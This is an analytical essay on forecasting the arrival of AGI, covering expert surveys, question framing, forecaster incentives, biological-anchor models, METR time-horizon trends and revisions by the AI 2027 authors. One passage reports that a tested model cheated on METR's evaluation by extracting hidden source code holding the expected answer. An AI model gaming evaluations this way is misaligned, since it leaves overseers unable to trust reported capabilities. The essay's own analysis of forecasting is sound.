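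The arrival of AGI may be even harder to predict than the date of a mathematical proof. Mathematicians know exactly what they want to prove, whereas AI researchers don't know which ideas they are missing, or whether they are missing any. AGI should arrive sooner if any one of several ideas would be enough, but forecasters would need a reason to believe that this is the case.

Opinions on what AGI requires can move a forecast by centuries. Sandkühler and colleagues list the median dates that several formal models give for very powerful AI. One model estimates the computing power needed by comparison with the brain and with evolution, and its median is 2052. Another is based on the insights still required, and its median is later than 3000. The models differ in other ways too, so the disagreement about what AGI requires probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

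Many people who predict AI from the growth of computing power assume that no new insight is necessary. Turing's prediction failed in this way, since the hardware arrived on time but the program didn't. The success of larger models since 2012 makes the assumption more reasonable, but it still needs an argument. Forecasters may also fail to think of the right possibility. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that observers in general, including people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had thought about advanced AI for years, did not foresee the rise of large language models. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help much if nobody has considered what ends up happening.

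### What people find easy

How hard a task is for people is a bad guide to how hard it is for machines, yet people naturally use it to judge how far machines have to go. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could already play checkers as well as an adult but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult.

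Early forecasters seem to have judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most visible predictions underestimated how complex perception and common sense are. Chess looked like the core of intelligence because few people play it well. Robots still can't fold laundry as well as the best people, even though nearly everyone can do it.

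AI researchers in 2023 made a similar mistake about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem, as Sandkühler and colleagues note. Both mathematical feats are likely to come much earlier than that. But Moravec's paradox is less helpful for predicting what machines will do next. Conversation is easy for people and was very hard for computers for decades, but then language models became good at it within a few years.

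This is a particular problem for forecasting HLMI, which requires machines to do every task and so cannot arrive until they can do the hardest one. The 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks in the survey at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Their date for HLMI should therefore depend mostly on the few tasks that remain, and people have a poor record of guessing which tasks those will be.

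### Test scores and useful work

Forecasters who use benchmarks still have to judge what a high score means, because the AI system may have seen the questions before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on the MMLU exam 57% of the time, which suggests that the exam may have been in its training data. Even if a system has not seen the questions, its score may not carry over to real work. In a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their work when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

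AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. The programmers' misjudgement matters more here, because they used the tools on their own work and were still wrong about whether they were saving time. An AI researcher who is asked how close machines are to human level relies on the same kind of impressions.

Judging by the economy can lead to the opposite error from judging by test scores, because economic effects can come long after the technology. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, the RAND review points out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Little change in the labour market is therefore only weak evidence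 that AGI is far away.

### Every task or every occupation

The wording of a question can change the answer by more than most real news about AI does. AI Impacts asked some randomly chosen respondents about HLMI, which covers every task, and the others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. As explained earlier, full automation should if anything come first. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

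| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Sandkühler and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. In *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee reviews the possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

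Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents to the other question might have allowed for wars or pandemics. But to explain the gap between the answers, they would have to expect disruptions likely and severe enough to delay AI by decades, and most respondents probably didn't read the question that closely.

Respondents may also have answered the question about occupations as if it asked when machines would actually replace workers, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap. The mistake is easy to make, even though the survey told respondents to ignore whether workers would be replaced. The RAND review makes it too, stating that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". For this to explain the gap, respondents must expect people to keep jobs for some seventy years after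 machines could do all of them better and more cheaply. Some economists might defend that, but hundreds of AI researchers probably didn't have it in mind.

Another possibility is that "task" made people think of mental work, while "occupation" made them think of physical work as well. Respondents who were asked about all tasks had first seen four examples from a list of 39 that included only about four physical tasks. If AI Impacts drew the examples at random, nearly two thirds of these respondents saw no physical task. But AI researchers don't seem to expect robots to be slow enough to explain the difference in answers. In the same survey, they expected robots to manage both laundry and house wiring within 20 years.

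The former employee's best guess is that people think of a task as narrow and well specified, while an occupation includes vaguer responsibilities. The examples could have strengthened this impression. Before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automatable later than any task on the survey's list of tasks. I think this explanation fits the evidence best, and it can be checked because the survey's data are public. If it is right, people who happened to get harder example tasks should have given later dates for all tasks.

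A commenter on the article suggests that respondents put full automation far in the future because they don't want to admit that it would mean AI taking control. That might be true of some, but machines that could do every task would raise the same worry, and respondents expected those much sooner.

Some of the gap may also come from the method. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, none more than about 50 years ahead. Any date after 2100 for them therefore comes from extending a curve beyond their answers. The curve also assumes that full automation is certain to happen eventually, which some of them may doubt. The former employee would treat 2116 as roughly "maybe never".

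People give different forecasts when the same question is asked in a different format. In 2023, the median forecast for HLMI was 34 years away among people asked how likely it was by certain years, and 17 years away among people asked for the year when it would reach certain probabilities. Sandkühler and colleagues also describe an extreme case from another study, in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

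Most reports of the survey mention only the earlier date. But "researchers expect AGI by 2047" is not a fair summary, because people with a settled view of when AGI will come would not give such different answers to such similar questions. Combining both sets of answers gives 2073, according to Adamczewski's analysis, though it's hard to say whose opinion that date represents.

### Who predicts, and what they gain

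Published forecasts come from people who chose to make them. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* notes that people who make public predictions expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys. In the database that Armstrong and Sotala used, AGI researchers were also more optimistic than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the difference at about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and about sixty years between the least optimistic.

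AI Impacts thinks that experts probably underestimate the time to human-level AI, perhaps by decades, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. This selection effect is plausible, but people who work on AGI may also know more about it, which would produce the same difference between their forecasts and other people's. Comparing the two groups shows that a forecast depends heavily on whom one asks, but it can't show which group is wrong.

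The record can also leave out doubters, because someone who argues that AGI is impossible gives no date to include among the 95 predictions. Early optimism may also look more common than it was, because people remembered the boldest predictions. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six pre-1980 predictions in its edited database were below the median of 30 years ahead. If early predictions were like later ones, the chance of this would be only 1.6%, but six is a small sample.

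Surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether this had distorted the results and found no large effect. Enthusiasts for the subject probably did not dominate, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought a lot about when AI would surpass people. But in all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

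Forecasters with good track records disagree about when AI will transform the world, so a track record isn't enough to decide whom to ask. The forecasting group Samotsvety expects the change sooner than the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did. An organiser who picks one group over the other therefore partly determines the answer.

Predicting an early date can help a company raise money or a researcher win a grant. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common suspicion that 15 to 25 years is the ideal prediction, because it is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to be refuted during their career. The cluster of predictions fits this suspicion, but it would look the same if people honestly thought AI was about two decades away. In prediction markets, people with a stake in AI companies could also push the odds towards an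 early date, especially where few others are trading.

Sceptics have incentives too. A researcher who has built a career on a rival approach would be vindicated if today's methods stalled. Predicting no AGI this year has also been right every year so far, so it is a safe prediction for anyone with a reputation to protect. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that forecasters who bet on their predictions also have a reason to favour the sceptical side. If AI brings enormous wealth, money won by betting on it will be worth very little to them, so betting against it pays better.

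There is little evidence on how much any of these motives changes the dates people predict. Armstrong and Sotala tested only one personal motive, the hope of living to see AGI, and it did not explain the predictions. Weak incentives for careful work may matter more. Forecasting platforms pay little or nothing, and some reward people for answering many questions, so forecasters have little reason to spend weeks on a hard one.

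Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep growing exponentially, and the industry then planned around his prediction until, in his words, it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 might attract enough money to bring the date forward, or alarm governments enough to delay it. Even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly would have to guess which effect the forecast would have.

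## Do models and trend lines forecast better than judgement?

A forecasting model replaces one hard judgement, the date of AGI, with several that look easier, such as how much computation AGI needs and how fast computers are getting cheaper. This may help, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. But the tournament's questions covered at most three years and concerned things people could already measure. Using a trend to forecast AGI still requires someone to judge what point on the trend corresponds to AGI.

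### When computers match the brain

The oldest method is to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, then find the year when a computer at a given price will match that. Hans Moravec did this in his 1998 paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He started with the retina, because programs could already do some of its work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's nerve tissue, so he multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s.

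In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the gap between them moves the forecast date by only about 11 years. Because growth is exponential, large errors about the brain change the date relatively little.

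The date this method gives depends heavily on the choice of computer. In 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to match it by 2030. The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate, and by the early 2020s a single high-end AI chip could perform more than 10¹⁴ simple operations a second. The 2020s now look like a better guess for human-level AI than they did in 1998, but Moravec, like Turing, gave little reason to expect that the right program would be ready when the hardware was.

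### Biological anchors

Modern AI systems learn their abilities in training, which takes far more computation than running them for a second. So in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She defined this as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

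She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much training a machine would need.

| Comparison | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, quick feedback | A network of roughly brain size that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
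| Neural network, slower feedback | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, very slow feedback | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even the largest estimate is too low. Each comparison gives a wide distribution of possible requirements, and Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce these requirements over time. She then estimated how much computation a developer could buy in each year:

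affordable computation = spending on one training run × operations per dollar

For each comparison, the model calculates the probability that the requirement is below the affordable amount in a given year. The weighted average of these probabilities is the model's estimate of the probability that someone could afford to train transformative AI that year.

Suppose that spending on computation doubles every two years, its price halves every two and a half, and better algorithms halve the amount required every two and a half. These round rates are close to Cotra's. Together they amount to 1.3 doublings of progress a year, so each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds about two and a half years to the forecast. A brain that runs for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, performs some 10²⁴ operations, while Cotra's estimate for evolution was about 10⁴¹. At these rates, a forecast based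 on evolution falls more than forty years later than one based on a brain's thirty years. The difference would be even larger in her model, because she assumed that spending could not keep growing so fast.

Her median was about 2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus median in 2020 was about 2070. The two forecasts concern somewhat different events, but if AGI arrives within the next decade, both will have been too late and the model will have been closer.

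The model's assumption about spending also compares well with judgement. Cotra assumed a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but published estimates for single models had passed $100 million by 2024.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because progress had been fast and larger language models kept improving, so she gave more weight to the kinds of training that need less computing power. She had also lowered her threshold, because she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, which would soon lead to the rest. That change is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which event to forecast, and she could not have derived it from trends in computing.

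Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had attacked Cotra's whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the amount of computation evolution needed is almost useless for estimating how much engineers will need, and that the errors probably made Cotra's dates too late. So far he looks right that they were too late. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way of bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. This defence works better for the upper bound than the lower. If an evolution-sized search would be enough, there's a limit to how much computation AGI can need, but a new algorithm could reduce the requirement below what any of the comparisons suggest.

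The RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, adds that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that better algorithms are hard to forecast when companies keep them secret. It also criticises the biological estimates on the grounds that modest changes to them can shift the date by decades. At the round rates above, shifting the date by even one decade requires changing the estimate by a factor of about 10,000. That isn't a modest change, though it is within the range of disagreement about the brain's computation.

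Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by including the effect of AI on AI research. His model requires an estimate of how quickly AI can take over research tasks, and the RAND review finds that this uncertain estimate largely determines the result. One reworking of these models with later data gives a central date around 2030.

### Extending the time horizon

METR's method starts from what AI systems can already do. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) to each system's successes and failures. One way to write it is

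chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The final step is to assume that *h* will keep doubling at a steady rate until it reaches some length the forecaster associates with AGI.

In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. It would have to double about 3.8 times to reach a working month, which is about 167 hours. The estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. In METR's January 2026 results, it was 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for models since 2019.

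A forecaster who requires 80% success has to start from a shorter horizon. The formula above gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*k*), which is a fifth of the 50% horizon when *k* is 0.86. That ratio is realistic, because the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, when the best 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The table therefore starts from 2.4 hours for 80% success.

| Horizon required | Doublings from February 2026 | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
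|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month at 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) at 50% | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| A working month at 80% | 6.1 | August 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| A working year at 80% | 9.7 | June 2028 | July 2029 | April 2031 |

These dates span more than four years, although they all come from the same measurements. The data can help choose between the columns but not the rows, because METR didn't measure which task length corresponds to AGI.

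Most of the calculation also lies beyond what METR could measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes only 0.4 of a doubling, and the other 3.4 doublings needed to reach a working month are extrapolation. The 80% horizon stays within the measured range for longer, and METR finds that it has followed a very similar trend. But METR (2026) points out that the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates. The fitted curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a system that gets better at very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result.

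In November METR published a new set of results with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

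As a rough check, a 40-hour working week would mean that the horizon doubled 1.7 times in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, or about once every 121 days. So far the middle column of the table is the closest. But METR changed its tasks in between, so part of the difference may come from the test. If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month around April 2027 and a working year around May 2028.

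*How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could significantly raise a model's time horizon. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. METR has since added longer tasks, but companies still have good reason to train on the kinds of work it tests.

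Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

The horizon also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Two forecasters could each take one of these figures as AI's time horizon in software and reach very different dates.

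### Two mistakes in extending a curve

Anyone who extends a trend has to decide how much of it to trust. In early 2025 Todd often split the difference between the fast trend since 2024 and the older, slower one. By METR's estimates, AI's time horizon doubles every 89 days on the fast trend and every 196 days on the slow one, so in a year it would grow about 17-fold or just under fourfold. A cautious forecaster who averaged the number of doublings would expect about eightfold growth, less than half the growth on the fast trend, which did continue.

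Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation when answering, and better software for running AI agents. All four have kept working so far, but he misjudged how fast they would advance AI together. He also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep doing so once it took up much of their computing budget. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the 3.6 months reported in November. The slowdown therefore hadn't appeared by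 then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. His correction was to think in doublings. This works only for low scores, because a score of 60% can't double. A better rule uses the odds of a correct answer, which are the percentage right divided by the percentage wrong. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. The same improvement takes a score from 10% to about 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

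Steady improvement therefore looks slow at first, then sudden, then slow again. A straight line extended from the first few points gives a forecast that is far too low, while one extended from the steep middle gives a forecast that is too high. Forecasts that are too low are probably more common, since new benchmarks usually begin with very low scores.

### What an automated coder requires

The AI Futures Project uses a time horizon to estimate the date of the automated coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. An early version of this method supported the dates in *AI 2027*. A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that version in June 2025.

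In one version of the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then all the doublings that could ever happen take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour and whatever horizon a coder needs. Titotal objected that the forecasters had given little evidence for this curve and that it fitted earlier measurements badly.

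Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea of an accelerating trend. He argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. He also argued that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no finite horizon, so the curve must become vertical at some point. The second argument is sound, but it does not justify 10% rather than 3%, and the date depends on that number.

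The forecasters who worked on *AI 2027* also disagreed among themselves. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

The project later built a more detailed model, in which growing computing power and better algorithms raise AI's abilities, and AI in turn speeds up research. The result still depends on the horizon a forecaster requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median requirement for an automated coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, a change he and his colleagues attribute to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This requires log₂ 3, or about 1.6, fewer doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, the date moves about six months earlier without any change in the trend.

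Kokotajlo's remaining requirement is a rise from 2.4 hours in February 2026 to 2,000 hours, which takes 9.7 doublings. At four months each, the doublings would end in spring 2029. His median was mid-2028, most of a year earlier, because he assumes that doublings will get shorter.

When Lifland compared his views with Kokotajlo's for the AI Futures Project, he thought their biggest difference outside the model's explicit numbers was "pure vibes-level". Kokotajlo felt that extrapolating the progress of coding agents led to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer. The model can be used to work out what follows from either view, but not to determine which is right.

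By August the team had decided that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether *any* finite horizon would be enough. They now give most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simple version of this method, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the automated coder arrived. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

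The present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The forecast is September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4 and spring 2030 with 1.04. An uplift of 20 is at least more clearly connected to replacing engineers than any particular horizon is.

The team also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and got dates similar to those from horizons and uplift. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident. But the same three people chose the numbers for all the methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

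Lifland also said in August that he was glad he had not simply believed the *AI 2027* model. Its forecast for a superhuman coder had been December 2028, while his own median had been 2030. At the time he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but that assessment did not last long.

### A speed-up the model nearly ruled out

On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

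Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the model was badly wrong about the present, before anyone could test its AGI forecasts.

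The team responded with several new extrapolations of when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simple trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team also reran their existing model and kept only the simulations that matched the reported speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. These simulations were at the extreme edge of what the team had thought plausible in August, so they may rest on the wrong explanation. When the team also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They could not establish why the original model had failed.

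The new forecasts depend heavily on one METR report whose best evidence is not public. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. It also warned that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the earlier period, it added, may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also asked why people were persuaded only by METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

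Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from other companies. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. He thinks benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that most real work is messier. Anthropic has not published as much detail, so he uses little if any of its data, and his evidence therefore doesn't directly contradict METR's report.

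METR found a similar gap in its own November results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could have a time horizon of a year on checkable software tasks and still be unable to choose a good research question. A forecaster using the horizon to predict when AGI will arrive would also need to know how fast that kind of judgement is improving, and no comparable trend line exists for it yet.

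## How far should past errors change today's forecasts?

Many forecasters have already changed their dates, some of them by decades. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median year for HLMI went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the December 2024 round. Portfolio points out that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 round, when the median was 2060 (Portfolio gives 2059), and the 2023 round, when it was 2047. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds. The date for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2116 to 2098, but was still 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

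The average forecast among Metaculus users moved further, from about 50 years away to about five (from about 2070 to about 2030) in five years, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). The forecast date then moved somewhat later in 2025 and 2026.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have moved their median dates for AGI both earlier and later, and the AI Futures Project has published the history of those medians.

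| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the project takes to mean a median of around 2070. The last row subtracts a year and a half because Kokotajlo and colleagues said their AGI dates had moved that much earlier. In that update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", they moved their dates because coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

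In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts much earlier in the project's new update. They now think an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's median for this had been about 2030. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

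News reports of revised forecasts are sometimes late or wrong. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on 12 October, presented Kokotajlo's January revision as news and said he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. His median was 2028 when he published *AI 2027*. In January he moved it to December 2030, and by October he had moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project had corrected similar articles in January. Some journalists had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with a new median, and some had mistaken the default dates on the project's website, which used Lifland's estimates, for his. A reader of such articles would think Kokotajlo had added seven years to his forecast, when he had added fewer than three.

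The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later. Its median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and later without that assumption. The panel's demanding definition of AGI probably explains some, but not all, of the two-decade gap between its forecast and those of the AI Futures authors.

### When a revision is a fault

A forecaster should change her forecast when she gets new evidence, but she should not be able to predict the direction of the change.

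Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035. A report is due next month, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will find AI speeding up its own development. If it does, she plans to raise her forecast to 61%. To be consistent, she must also plan to lower it to 31% if it doesn't, because

0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 0.40

Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If that average were 50%, she would already have reason to say 50%. She can think a fall is more likely than a rise, as in this example, but then the rise must be larger than the fall.

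A single large revision can therefore be reasonable, but a long run of revisions in the same direction is suspicious. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being towards earlier dates would have been 1 in 32. He had initially discounted the forecasts of people who work on AI and AI safety because he thought they tend to expect AGI too soon, and the discount was probably too large. He also seems to have been slow to take in evidence he already had. He thinks he moved in January 2024 partly because he was still digesting an argument that Cotra had published earlier.

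The surveys give weaker evidence of a fault. The median moved earlier three times in a row, but three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. AI Impacts also surveyed different people each time. The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 looks reasonable if ChatGPT surprised researchers, and their poor forecasts of its abilities suggest it did.

A forecaster can also revise her forecast too much. One check is to square each change in her probability and add up the squares until the question is settled, including the final jump to 0 or 1. If she is consistent, the total should average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her starting probability. Someone who starts at 50% should therefore expect a total of 0.25. Three 30-point swings already total 0.27, so a forecaster who makes them is probably reacting too strongly to news. This check requires her probabilities for a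 fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, and median years alone aren't enough.

A forecast date can also move because the question has changed. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues decided to assume in later forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, only some of them had allowed for governments slowing AI down. Dropping that allowance moves a forecast earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI, so their dates from before and after August are not strictly comparable.

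The November revisions drew a complaint that follows directly from the rule. thezvi wrote that many of them looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". The same blogger argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report must have made a mistake before it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

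In general, a consistent forecaster who gave a result a 4% chance should change her mind a lot if it happens. There was less reason to do so in this case, because much of the news was already public. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and METR's figure was about two. People who had trusted the company's estimate had little reason to change their forecasts much in November. People who had distrusted it learned that outside researchers broadly agreed, though those researchers had relied on the company's data.

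### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI has been twenty years away for decades. Forecasters can give that same estimate every year without contradicting themselves, even though it sounds like proof of bad forecasting.

Suppose that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it stays away for 20 years is

(1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

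so the median is 20 years off. If a year passes without AGI, the same calculation starts again from the new year, and the median is still 20 years off. It will stay there for as long as nothing happens.

This is consistent with the rule about revisions, even though the forecaster can be almost certain that next year she will name a later date. The small chance of a much earlier arrival offsets the likely delay. With a yearly chance of 3.4%, the average wait is about 29.4 years. There is a 96.6% chance that her expected date moves one year later, and a 3.4% chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, about 28.4 years before the date she expected. The expected shifts in the two directions are equal, because 0.966 × 1 and 0.034 × 28.4 are both about 0.97 years.

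Sixty years without AGI would not be very surprising either. At 3.4% a year, the chance is about one in eight.

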